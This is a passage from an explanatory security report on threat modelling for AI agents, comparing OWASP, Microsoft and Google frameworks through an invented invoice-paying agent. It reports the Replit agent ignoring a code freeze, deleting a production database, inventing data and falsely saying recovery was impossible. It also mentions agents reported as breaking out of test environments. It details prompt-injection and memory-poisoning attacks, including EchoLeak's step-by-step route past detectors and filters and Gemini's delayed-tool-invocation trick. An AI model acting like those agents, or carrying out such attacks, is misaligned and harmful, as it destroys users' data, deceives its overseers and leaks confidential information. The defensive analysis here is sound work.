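| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A model, tool or agent from outside is malicious or compromised | T17 |
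| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker gets the agent to run harmful code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the agent stores or retrieves | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without properly checking the sender or content | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and grows | T5 |
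| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People make harmful decisions because they trust the agent too much | T15, part of T10 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully | T7, T13 |

Cascading Failures (ASI08) is broader than its nearest match, T5, which begins with a model's false statement. ASI08 can begin with any fault, including a corrupted tool or a malicious input.

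Sotiropoulos's slides, hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are a convenient summary, but their explanation of how ASI08 works mistakenly repeats the text for ASI06, which describes poisoned memory. The one-line overview and the example for ASI08 are correct. A few names also vary between slides (ASI01 appears as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack"), so a threat model should give the code as well as the name.

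#### How OWASP compiled it

OWASP (2025) says in its press release that over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed to more than a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos lists NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus, JPMorgan and Microsoft among the organisations consulted. According to OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative*, the expert reviewers include Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collyer of the Alan Turing Institute, and specialists from Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and the security company Zenity.

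With so many contributors, the list probably includes every danger that practitioners already talk about. But several reviewers work for companies that sell agents or products to protect them. The launch post and slides also give no formula for choosing or ordering the entries, so ASI03 may not be measurably worse than ASI04.

#### The incidents behind the entries

In the launch post, OWASP presents the entries as a response to real events and names one for six of the ten:

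- **ASI01:** EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data
- **ASI02:** an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant
- **ASI04:** an exploit of an MCP tool for GitHub, the code-hosting service
- **ASI05:** an attack that made the agent AutoGPT run hostile code
- **ASI06:** an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini
- **ASI10:** the deletion of a production database by a coding agent from the company Replit

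The post names no incident for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust.

Two of the six show how loosely the categories fit. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker added an instruction to the assistant's public code telling it to wipe users' systems, and Amazon unknowingly released it, but the instruction didn't work as intended. OWASP cites this case as tool misuse in the launch post and as a supply-chain attack in the guide. The guide also lists the Replit case under supply-chain attacks, while the top ten uses it as the example of a rogue agent. Yet Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* notes that the Replit case involved no attacker, and the guide's account of it gives no sign of a compromised supplier.

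Counts of incidents by category therefore depend heavily on who sorted them. A company that records its own incidents would do better to describe each one in a sentence and add every code that fits.

Help Net Security reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* connects nearly every category in the top ten to published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats. OWASP now links prompt injection to six of the ten categories.

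### Least agency

Along with the top ten, OWASP promoted a principle called least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Hughes's summary lists it as a remedy for tool misuse, next to the older principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions it needs.

The two principles can lead to different designs. The invoice agent must be able to make payments, so least privilege leaves it with that permission. Under least agency, the designer also considers which parts of a payment the agent needs to decide. The agent has to match an invoice to a purchase order, which takes some judgement. It doesn't need to choose the account number or the amount, because the application can copy the number from the supplier's record and refuse any amount above the sum on the order. With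 those two changes, the agent keeps the same key and tools, but a hidden instruction in an attachment can no longer supply a new account number.

The supplier's record then becomes the weak point. If the agent can still edit it, an attacker can have the agent change the account number and then pay the invoice. To prevent this, the company would have to apply least privilege again by removing the agent's permission to edit the record, or require a person to confirm each change.

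No one has a measure of the minimum autonomy a task needs, so teams will disagree about it. Cutting autonomy also tends to create work for people. If the company lowered the approval limit from €2,000 to zero, the clerk would have to review all 40 invoices a day, and a tired clerk may approve a false one. When reviewers are overloaded, OWASP advises automating low-risk approvals so that people can focus on the risky ones. The invoice agent could pay automatically when the supplier, account and amount all match earlier records, and send every other invoice to the clerk, whatever the sum.

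### Using the guide to enumerate and the top ten to prioritise

The guide is a better place to start threat modelling than the top ten, which TechRepublic advises organisations to start with. The top ten is better than nothing, but it has no entry for untraceability. It covers resource overload only where an agent makes too many calls to an expensive service, and it focuses more on people who overtrust an agent than on people who have too many requests to read. Someone who started with the top ten could easily miss the junk invoices, the exhausted clerk and the incomplete log.

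The top ten is more useful once the long list exists. Fifteen threats are too many to treat equally, and the top ten gives a team a rough idea of which ones worry specialists most. Sotiropoulos also suggests which entries to focus on for each of eight kinds of agent. For a single agent built in-house, the suggested entries are ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI05, ASI06, ASI09 and ASI10. For a group of agents inside one company, they are ASI03, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10.

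The invoice system is a small group of agents, so it belongs in the second category. Following that advice literally would leave out goal hijacking and tool misuse, the most obvious ways to steal from this company. Combining the two categories would include both threats, but then every entry except the supply chain would be a priority, nine of the ten.

Even supply chain threats are hard to dismiss, because a company that builds its own agent may well depend on components it did not choose. In March 2026, an attacker placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach language models. Help Net Security reports that the backdoored component was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period.

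The company therefore has to set its own priorities, starting from who can attack and what they could take. ASI01 and ASI02 come first because anyone with the mailbox address can attempt them, and a successful attacker could take up to €2,000 per payment without a clerk seeing it. ASI06 follows because one false note could affect many payments. ASI03 needs a stolen key or a mistake in the permissions, which is harder to arrange but could cost more. ASI05 goes last because the agent runs no code. The reviewer then adds T4, T8 and T10 from the guide.

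Ranking threats by incident count would give this company a less suitable order. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, and Help Net Security reports that coding agents account for most of the new attack data. Running hostile code is a central danger for coding agents but a remote one for an agent that pays invoices.

The short list is also easier to explain to people outside the security team. The company's finance director is unlikely to read about 15 threats but may well read one page on five of them, each with its ASI code and a possible loss in euros. OWASP has published a table that matches the top ten to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, so a company can use the codes to show auditors and suppliers which requirements deal with which threat.

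### The AIVSS project's ten core risks

OWASP also has a list of ten core risks, which is easy to confuse with the top ten. It comes from the project behind AIVSS, the scoring scheme that Aviv and colleagues used. The project released version 0.8 on OWASP's behalf in March 2026. In an appendix, OWASP matches each top-ten entry to one primary core risk and to others that overlap with it. The table shows the primary matches.

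| AIVSS core risk | Top-ten entries |
|---|---|
| 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse | ASI02, ASI05 |
| 2. Agent Access Control Violation | ASI03, ASI10 |
| 3. Agent Cascading Failures | ASI08 |
| 4. Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | ASI07 |
| 5. Agent Identity Impersonation | ASI09 |
| 6. Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | ASI06 |
| 7. Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction | None |
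| 8. Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | ASI04 |
| 9. Agent Untraceability | None |
| 10. Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | ASI01 |

This list has separate entries for untraceability, which the top ten lacks, and for unsafe interaction with critical systems, such as production infrastructure or financial systems. For the invoice agent, the second entry would directly cover the connection to the payment system, which the top ten covers only through tool misuse and stolen authority.

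Rogue agents, on the other hand, have no entry, because the AIVSS project treats them as the result of other failures, in access control, traceability and the enforcement of goals. That is a sensible way to organise repairs, since a developer can fix a permission but can't directly fix "rogueness". The project's pairing of misplaced trust in an agent with identity impersonation is less convincing, because a company's genuine agent can mislead a clerk without impersonating anyone.

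The project lists its core risks in descending order of severity as judged by experts. Its December 2025 survey of contributors gave a different order. Access control came first in the survey, and goal manipulation, which is last on the project's list, was close behind. Cascading failures, third on the project's list, ranked among the lowest. The average scores were close together, and the highest and lowest differed by only 31% of the possible range. A team shouldn't read much into a risk's position in either ranking.

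The agreement between OWASP's lists is not independent confirmation. The AIVSS document describes the top ten as largely based on its core risks, while Sotiropoulos says the top ten builds on the initiative's earlier work. The projects also share contributors. Michael Bargury of Zenity reviewed the top ten and co-leads AIVSS, and Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, contributed to both the guide and the top ten.

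### What a top ten leaves out

A top-ten list will omit some real threats, such as untraceability. It also omits most ordinary threats, because OWASP limits even the longer guide to threats that are specific to agents and refers readers to its separate lists for web applications, programming interfaces and language models. If a thief uses the clerk's stolen password to approve a payment of €9,000, the company loses the money even if the agent worked perfectly, so its threat model should also cover password theft.

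The top ten also can't serve as a test plan, because an entry such as "Tool Misuse & Exploitation" doesn't specify what input to try or what result counts as a pass. Someone has to write the test for the invoice agent, which would involve switching off the checking agent and sending an invoice for €1,800 in a real supplier's name with a different bank account. The system passes only if it holds the payment and alerts the clerk. People can learn to attack agents on FinBot, OWASP's practice application, but this tests their skills, not the company's system.

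The tester also has to repeat the test with different wording, because a model can respond differently to similar emails. If the system passes all 50 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. That matters because a fraudster may be able to send invoices every day and would need only one failure.

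## Adding failure modes from Microsoft and design principles from Google

OWASP's guide identified 15 threats to the invoice agent, most of which involve an attacker. Microsoft, which builds agents itself, lists failure modes, including accidents and harms that develop slowly as well as attacks. It revised the list after a year of attacking deployed systems. Google, which also builds agents, names only two main risks and devotes much of its paper to how to design agents to limit the damage from a failure.

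### Microsoft's first taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. According to Microsoft, the team catalogued failures it had found in the company's own agents, asked other Microsoft groups to vet the list, and interviewed outside developers. Bryan, Severi and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* also covers kinds of agent that they expected to see in future, so some entries are predictions.

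The taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Security failures damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving some users worse service than others. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing failures also occur in other generative AI systems but are more likely or more harmful in agents.

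| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Agent compromise; agent injection; agent impersonation; agent provisioning poisoning; agent flow manipulation; multi-agent jailbreaks | Intra-agent responsible AI issues; harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation leading to user safety issues |
| **Existing** | Cross-domain prompt injection; poisoned or stolen memory; poisoned knowledge bases; ways around human approval; compromised or malicious tools; wrong permissions; excessive agency; poor isolation from other systems; exhausted resources; lost records of where data came from | Hallucinations; misread instructions; amplified bias; users' unhealthy attachment to an agent; agents that pass as people; approval requests too unclear for real consent; too little transparency and accountability |

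Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-domain prompt injection". The six novel security failures all concern systems with several agents. An attacker may take over an existing agent (compromise), add a malicious one (injection), pass it off as a genuine one (impersonation), corrupt the process that creates new agents (provisioning poisoning), or make the system skip or reorder its steps (flow manipulation). In a multi-agent jailbreak, the agents' exchanges produce a forbidden instruction that a filter would have caught if it had arrived whole.

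"Novel" here means new to generative AI, though not necessarily new to computing. In the impersonation example, an attacker adds a second agent named "security_agent", and the system sends work to it instead of the real one. Older software that finds its components by name can have the same weakness.

The safety entries differ most from OWASP's lists. Harms of allocation arise when an agent has to balance people's interests and nobody has told it how. In one scenario, an agent that manages calendars for a worldwide company favours staff in the United States, so staff elsewhere get the inconvenient hours. Organisational knowledge loss happens more slowly, for example when a company hands its financial records to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts.

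Bryan and colleagues also list eight effects separately from the failures, including denial of service, incorrect decisions and harm to users. This separation is useful in a threat model because one cause can have several effects, and a team that writes "wrong payment" as a threat has recorded an effect without saying what to fix. Their list of failures leaves out weaknesses that an agent merely inherits from its model, and they don't consider it exhaustive.

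For the invoice agent, the safety column suggests three additions, none of which needs an attacker:

- **Knowledge loss.** After two years, nobody in the accounts department can match invoices to purchase orders by hand, so an outage stops all payments.
- **Allocation.** The company never set an order of payment, and the agent keeps paying large suppliers first while small ones wait.
- **Consent.** The approval request shows the clerk €2,600 and the supplier's name but leaves out the account number, so the clerk cannot judge the payment.

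### The email assistant experiment

The paper includes one experiment, on memory poisoning. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could answer an email, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided for itself what to save in memory and when to consult that memory. The test used 30 emails, ten for each action, and the ten that called for an answer all concerned internal code.

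Before any of these, the assistant received one poisoned email. It looked like a routine question from a colleague but also contained an instruction to send copies of future replies about code to an outside address.

In the first trial, the attack succeeded for four of the ten relevant emails. For the other six, the assistant answered without consulting its memory. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to require a memory search before every reply, and the success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

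The test used only ten emails, so its four successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. It also used only one model, now an old one, and an assistant with no check on what it saved. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a current product.

The increase occurred because the assistant had resisted the attack only by failing to check its memory, and a change meant to make it more careful removed that accidental protection. The invoice agent checks its notes on a supplier for every invoice, so it resembles the second version of the assistant. Bryan and colleagues recommend that something outside the agent validate each update to memory.

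### Version 2.0

Microsoft released version 2.0 in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision.

One was the rapid spread of open-source software for running agents. Microsoft's example is OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. More than 1,800 exposed installations leaked keys and other credentials within a week, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. Another was the spread of MCP. In 2025, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.

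Microsoft also found that the first version did not specifically cover computer-use agents, which use the same windows and buttons as a person and had moved from research into ordinary products. Finally, the red team could now draw on twelve months of tests on deployed systems.

The revision added seven failure modes. The last column applies them to the invoice system.

| Failure mode | Meaning | In the invoice system |
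|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component brings in plain-language instructions that change an agent's behaviour | A prompt template from a public library favours one supplier |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | An email presents a change of bank account as a normal step in paying |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims powers that another agent doesn't verify | The checking agent claims authority to approve payments |
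| Computer-use visual attack | Content on a screen looks harmless to people but instructs the agent | None while the agent works only through its five tools |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a task biases later steps, with no single step setting off a control | The first message in a long thread prepares the agent to accept a later false claim |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents trust tools connected through these protocols | Depends on whether the company uses MCP |
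| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | The agent tells a stranger which payments need approval |

Some of these failure modes overlap. For example, a malicious tool description from a public registry fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Microsoft separates goal hijacking from the older entry on agent compromise because an attacker can redirect an agent's goal without taking over the whole agent. This distinction helps investigators, though both failures may need the same fix.

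Capability disclosure belongs on the invoice agent's list, since none of OWASP's 17 threats covers it directly. Microsoft notes that a chatbot that leaks its instructions mostly embarrasses its owner, whereas an agent that does so gives an attacker a plan of the system. Suppose a supplier asks why a payment is late, and the agent replies that amounts above €2,000 wait for a clerk. The supplier may be honest, but anyone who reads that reply knows to send a false invoice for €1,950. The company can avoid this by leaving the figure out of the agent's instructions and having the payment system enforce the limit.

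### A year of red-teaming

In the first version, Bryan and colleagues called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode. The tests confirmed this judgement, as it was the red team's most reliable way into a system. Memory poisoning was also frequent, often combined with indirect prompt injection. Testers defeated human approval more often than any other control.

Other findings led to new entries for session context contamination and capability disclosure. Session context contamination worked well and was hard to detect, because each step looked normal and most systems could not analyse a whole session. Capability disclosure made many of the most damaging attacks possible, and testers often got an agent to reveal its capabilities just by asking.

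In its announcement, Microsoft gives frequencies only in words, such as "high" and "very high". It doesn't give the number of engagements, the systems involved, or how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell whether human approval failed in nine tests out of ten or in six. Microsoft also writes that the tests disproved some earlier predictions, but doesn't name them. The frequencies also depend on which attacks the testers chose to try. They are evidence that these attacks work on real products, but a company shouldn't use them to estimate how often criminals will attempt each one.

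Red-teaming is also biased toward finding what an attacker can do, because its testers play the attacker. All seven additions describe attacks or leaks that help attackers, and none describes an agent that causes harm while everyone around it is acting in good faith.

### Failures that need no attacker

OWASP covers this kind of failure mainly in two entries, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors (T7) and Rogue Agents (ASI10). ASI10 is broader. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* applies it both to agents that drift from their intended scope and to compromised agents, so a threat model should specify which case it covers.

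Microsoft's first taxonomy describes several ways an agent can go wrong by itself. In one scenario, an agent that adds entries to a database finds that storage is running out and deletes existing entries to make room. In another, a user discussing one record in a table asks the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent misunderstands and deletes the table. In a third, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the personnel system dismisses the employee.

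Only the first case fits T7 well, because the agent sacrifices something valuable to meet its goal. The second is a misunderstanding, which the top ten classifies as tool misuse. In the third, the agent had more power than its job required. The three cases also need different fixes. The first agent's owner should state what it must preserve, the second agent needs to ask before deleting anything, and the third should lose the permission to dismiss people.

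The invoice agent could fail like the agent that ran out of storage. Suppose the company tells it to reduce the number of invoices that don't match the supplier records. Because the agent can edit those records, it could change them to match the invoices. There would be fewer mismatches, but the company would be less likely to catch a fraudster. A reviewer can find such cases by looking for the most harmful way to satisfy each instruction.

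### The Replit database deletion

The best-known failure without an attacker happened in July 2025 and involved Replit, whose service builds software from descriptions in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an application.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts about Replit. On 12 July, Lemkin described building a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July, he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with invented data and false reports. Then the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

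SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and repeated the instruction many times, with eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and to "panicking" when database queries returned nothing. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

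The agent then said that recovery was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and on 19 July reported that it had worked. SaaStr calls the false statement deception but also gives a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The invented data and false reports are harder to explain that way. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

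On 20 July, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

The deletion was possible because development and live use shared one database, an arrangement SaaStr admits it had never imagined. A developer testing a half-finished feature was therefore working on real customer data. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, so it was as weak as a €2,000 ceiling that exists only in the invoice agent's instructions.

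According to SaaStr, Replit announced within 72 hours separate databases for development and production, better rollback, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the database separation was initially in beta testing and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application uses the production database while the editor continues to use the development one.

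Separating the databases is the most convincing of these repairs because it protects the live data whatever the agent does in development. The planning mode is weaker because, as SaaStr points out, it lets a user talk to the agent safely during a freeze but doesn't enforce the freeze once the user leaves that mode.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement about the deletion. That is good advice for an owner, but it helps only after the harm is done. The invented company could apply both lessons by testing new versions of its agent on copies of the supplier records and checking its backups without asking the agent.

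Other agents have caused damage without an outside attacker. Vanlightly describes a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

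### Google's two risks

In their May 2025 paper for Google, Díaz and colleagues group the dangers of agents into two categories. Rogue actions are those that are unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised release of private information.

"Rogue" has a broader meaning here than in OWASP's ASI10. It covers an agent that obeys a hidden instruction, one that misunderstands its user, and one that mistakes the purpose of a website button and accidentally buys something. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire for developers, keeps this definition and includes both accidents and attacks. The damage depends mostly on what the agent can do, so the designer can start by limiting the agent's capabilities without first predicting every cause.

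Two headings are a quick way to check a longer list of threats, but they are too few to guide the search for them. None of the 15 threats on the invoice agent's OWASP list is simply a data leak, yet the agent reads every supplier's prices and bank details and can email anyone. A fraudster could ask it for a competitor's latest order, or the agent could attach the wrong file to a routine confirmation. The reviewer should therefore add disclosure as a separate threat, since the payment ceiling does not protect against it.

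### Three design principles

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles for the design of agents.

**Agents must have well-defined human controllers.** The system has to distinguish its controllers' instructions from all other text it receives, and ask them to confirm critical or irreversible actions. An agent shared by several people needs its own identity and clear rules about who may ask for what. In the invented company, the clerks are the controllers, so a supplier's email can provide information about an invoice but should not be allowed to change how the agent works. Models can't reliably separate controllers' instructions from other text, so the company also has to limit the agent's tools.

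**Agents' powers must have limits.** Díaz and colleagues extend least privilege by making an agent's permissions change with its task, so that an agent cannot delete files while it is doing creative writing. The invoice agent could lose its power to edit supplier records while it processes an invoice and regain it only when a clerk opens a request to update a record. It would still have all five tools over a week, but an attacker could exploit fewer of them through a hostile invoice.

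**Agents' actions and planning must be observable.** Developers should keep full logs, including the agent's intermediate reasoning where possible, and label each action according to whether it only reads information or changes something. The invoice agent only reads information when it looks up a purchase order, but it changes something when it sends an email, edits a record or makes a payment. A reviewer with little time should examine the actions that change something first.

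### Fixed rules and model-based defences

To apply these principles, Díaz and colleagues combine two layers of defence. The first is a set of policy engines, ordinary programs that intercept each action and allow it, block it or ask the user. In their example, a policy engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Its decision can also depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has recently read something from a suspicious source.

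Fixed rules are predictable and easy to test, but they capture little context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted, or it may be a way to steal the document. Writing rules for every combination of actions is also a lot of work.

The second layer uses AI models to assess risks that the rules don't cover, including unanticipated attacks. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, run smaller guard models over inputs and outputs, and may use another model to estimate whether a plan will end badly. These defences can fail unpredictably, and Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

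The invoice system shows why no layer is enough on its own. If a guard model caught 95% of hostile invoices, a fraudster who sent 20 would get one past it on average. The €2,000 ceiling would limit the loss from that invoice, but it applies to each payment separately. An agent under an attacker's control could make 40 payments in a day and lose €80,000 without a clerk seeing any of them. A policy engine that counts earlier payments could stop the agent at, say, €15,000 a day. The company would base that limit on its normal spending and accept that a busy day will sometimes exceed it.

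Google's evidence for this approach is thin. Díaz and colleagues report no measurements of how much either layer reduces successful attacks, and they describe the framework as "aspirational" in their abstract. They argue for using both layers because each has known weaknesses, which is reasonable but gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

Google has since applied the same mixture of fixed and probabilistic defences to agents in its Chrome browser, where it names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat and aims to make attacks difficult and expensive. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an open-source agent from Google that handles customers' returns. Its designers assume that an attacker may manipulate the agent, so they put safeguards outside the model to verify actions and block dangerous requests. Like the invented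 company's agent, this one reads messages from strangers and can send money out.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, finds Google's paper less strict than another paper from June 2025 on design patterns for agents. Under that paper's rule, untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. Google asks developers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text and to add defences, which leaves some risk that the distinction fails.

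The stricter rule would change the invoice system considerably, because every task begins with an email from outside. The agent could still read an invoice and find the purchase order, but the email could not trigger a payment. Ordinary software would pay the account number already on file, and only if the purchase order matched a delivery record from the warehouse. A false invoice would have no effect on payments. Bills without a purchase order, such as those for electricity or an emergency repair, would go to the clerk.

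## Checking for goal hijacking, poisoned memory and poisoned tools

Under the stricter design, the invoice agent would still read text that outsiders wrote. A reviewer can check for hijacking by listing every channel through which such text reaches the model and noting how long it stays there.

### Six channels for outsiders' text

| Channel | Example in the invoice system | How long the text stays in the prompt |
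|---|---|---|
| Messages | A supplier's email | Until the agent finishes the invoice |
| Documents | A PDF with white text on a white background | Until the agent finishes the invoice |
| Tool results | A purchase order with a comment field that suppliers can fill in | Until the agent finishes, and again at every new lookup |
| Earlier steps of a session | The agent's summary of a long email thread | Until the session ends |
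| Stored memory | A note about a supplier | Whenever the agent deals with that supplier, until someone deletes the note |
| Tool descriptions | The description of a currency converter from a public registry | Always, until the company removes the tool |

In each channel, the attack works through the planning loop. If the outsider's text makes a harmful step look like part of the job, the model may generate that step, and the application will carry it out. The application then adds the result to the prompt, where it can make another harmful step look normal.

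The instructions in hostile messages and documents are often close to the agent's real task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

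Because the agent requests tool results itself, developers can easily forget that an outsider may have written part of them. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a GitHub tool that an attacker manipulates into returning suggestions for further actions. The agent treats these suggestions as guidance and carries them out with its own credentials.

Earlier messages can mislead an agent even if none of them looks alarming on its own. A fraudster's first email might mention a merger, the second might introduce a new finance contact, and the third might give a new bank account. By the time the third email arrives, the agent's prompt contains two exchanges in which it accepted the story.

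Stored memory carries the same problem into later sessions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until the agent stores the rule and books chartered flights as free.

### A harmful action, a changed goal and a lasting change

If a hostile email makes the invoice agent send one supplier's prices to a stranger, and the agent then processes the invoice normally, the attacker has caused a single harmful action. If the email instead makes the agent adopt the task of paying everything this supplier claims to be owed, the attacker has changed the agent's goal, and the agent may look for old bills and pay them one after another. In both cases, the next invoice starts with a clean prompt. But if the agent saves a note that this supplier needs no bank check, the effect returns next month, even if someone has deleted the email.

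The three cases need different responses. If the email caused a single action, the company has to deal with that action. If the email changed the agent's goal, the company has to examine every step the agent has taken since reading it. If the email changed the agent's memory, the company also has to find the note and recheck every invoice the note could have affected.

OWASP and Microsoft divide these cases differently. The table shows the closest entries.

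| What the attacker changes | OWASP's guide | OWASP's top ten | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | T2, sometimes T6 | ASI02, sometimes ASI01 | Cross-domain prompt injection |
| The goal of the task | T6 | ASI01 | Goal hijacking |
| Later steps in the same session | T1 | ASI06 | Session context contamination |
| Later sessions | T1 | ASI06 | Memory poisoning |
| Any task, through a tool's description | T16, T17 | ASI04 | Supply chain compromise, MCP and plugin abuse |

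OWASP distinguishes only loosely between an agent's actions and its goals. Its scenarios for goal manipulation (T6) include an agent stuck in endless self-analysis, even though that agent has no new goal. One of its scenarios for tool misuse (T2) begins with an attacker manipulating the agent's goal. Microsoft's definition of goal hijacking is narrower because it covers only hostile instructions that look consistent with the agent's legitimate task.

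Microsoft's division is more useful for memory. OWASP counts the text of the current session as short-term memory, so T1 and ASI06 cover both a misleading email thread and a false note that lasts for months. Yet OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, identifies persistence as the central issue. A threat model should list the thread and the note separately, because ending the session removes only the thread.

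### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, OWASP's example of goal hijacking, exploited the way Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The company Aim Security built a working version in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection detector misses it.
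2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the hostile email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should remove outside links, but it overlooks one way of writing them.
4. The employee's application tries to load the image automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything.
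5. The application blocks images from unapproved sites, but this address goes through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passes the details to the attacker's server.

The attack had to get past the detector, the link filter and the list of approved sites, so any one of them could have stopped the automatic leak. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it in June.

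EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of ten, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

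EchoLeak also fits the goal hijacking category poorly. Copilot still answered the employee's question and leaked data while doing so, which is closer to a single harmful action. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with a variant in which Copilot emails old messages and attachments to an outsider, but in the attack Reddy and Gujral describe, Copilot could not send email by itself.

A company could remove an agent's email tool and still lose data through an image. The clerk's approval screen in the invoice system should therefore show the agent's text without loading any images or links.

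A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a user's Gmail inbox. The agent sent the data from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers might not have noticed. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

### The Gemini memory attack

Google's Gemini can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) reports that in February 2025, Johann Rehberger and other researchers showed how a document could plant false facts in this memory.

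Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, such as the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack that got around this defence by delaying the tool call until the user replied. A user asks Gemini to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. The instructions make Gemini include in its summary a request to save certain false facts if the user replies with a common word. The summary ends with a harmless question that invites such a reply. When the user answers, Gemini saves the facts as if the user had asked it to.

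In the demonstration, Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. When later asked the user's age, it relied on the false memory. Sotiropoulos's slides describe wrong answers and attacker-influenced behaviour weeks later. A stored fact could plausibly have those effects, but this demonstration did not show them.

The attack combines two of Microsoft's categories. The document first contaminates the session, and the user's reply then turns the contamination into a lasting memory. A control that only checks whether the latest message came from the user would approve the save.

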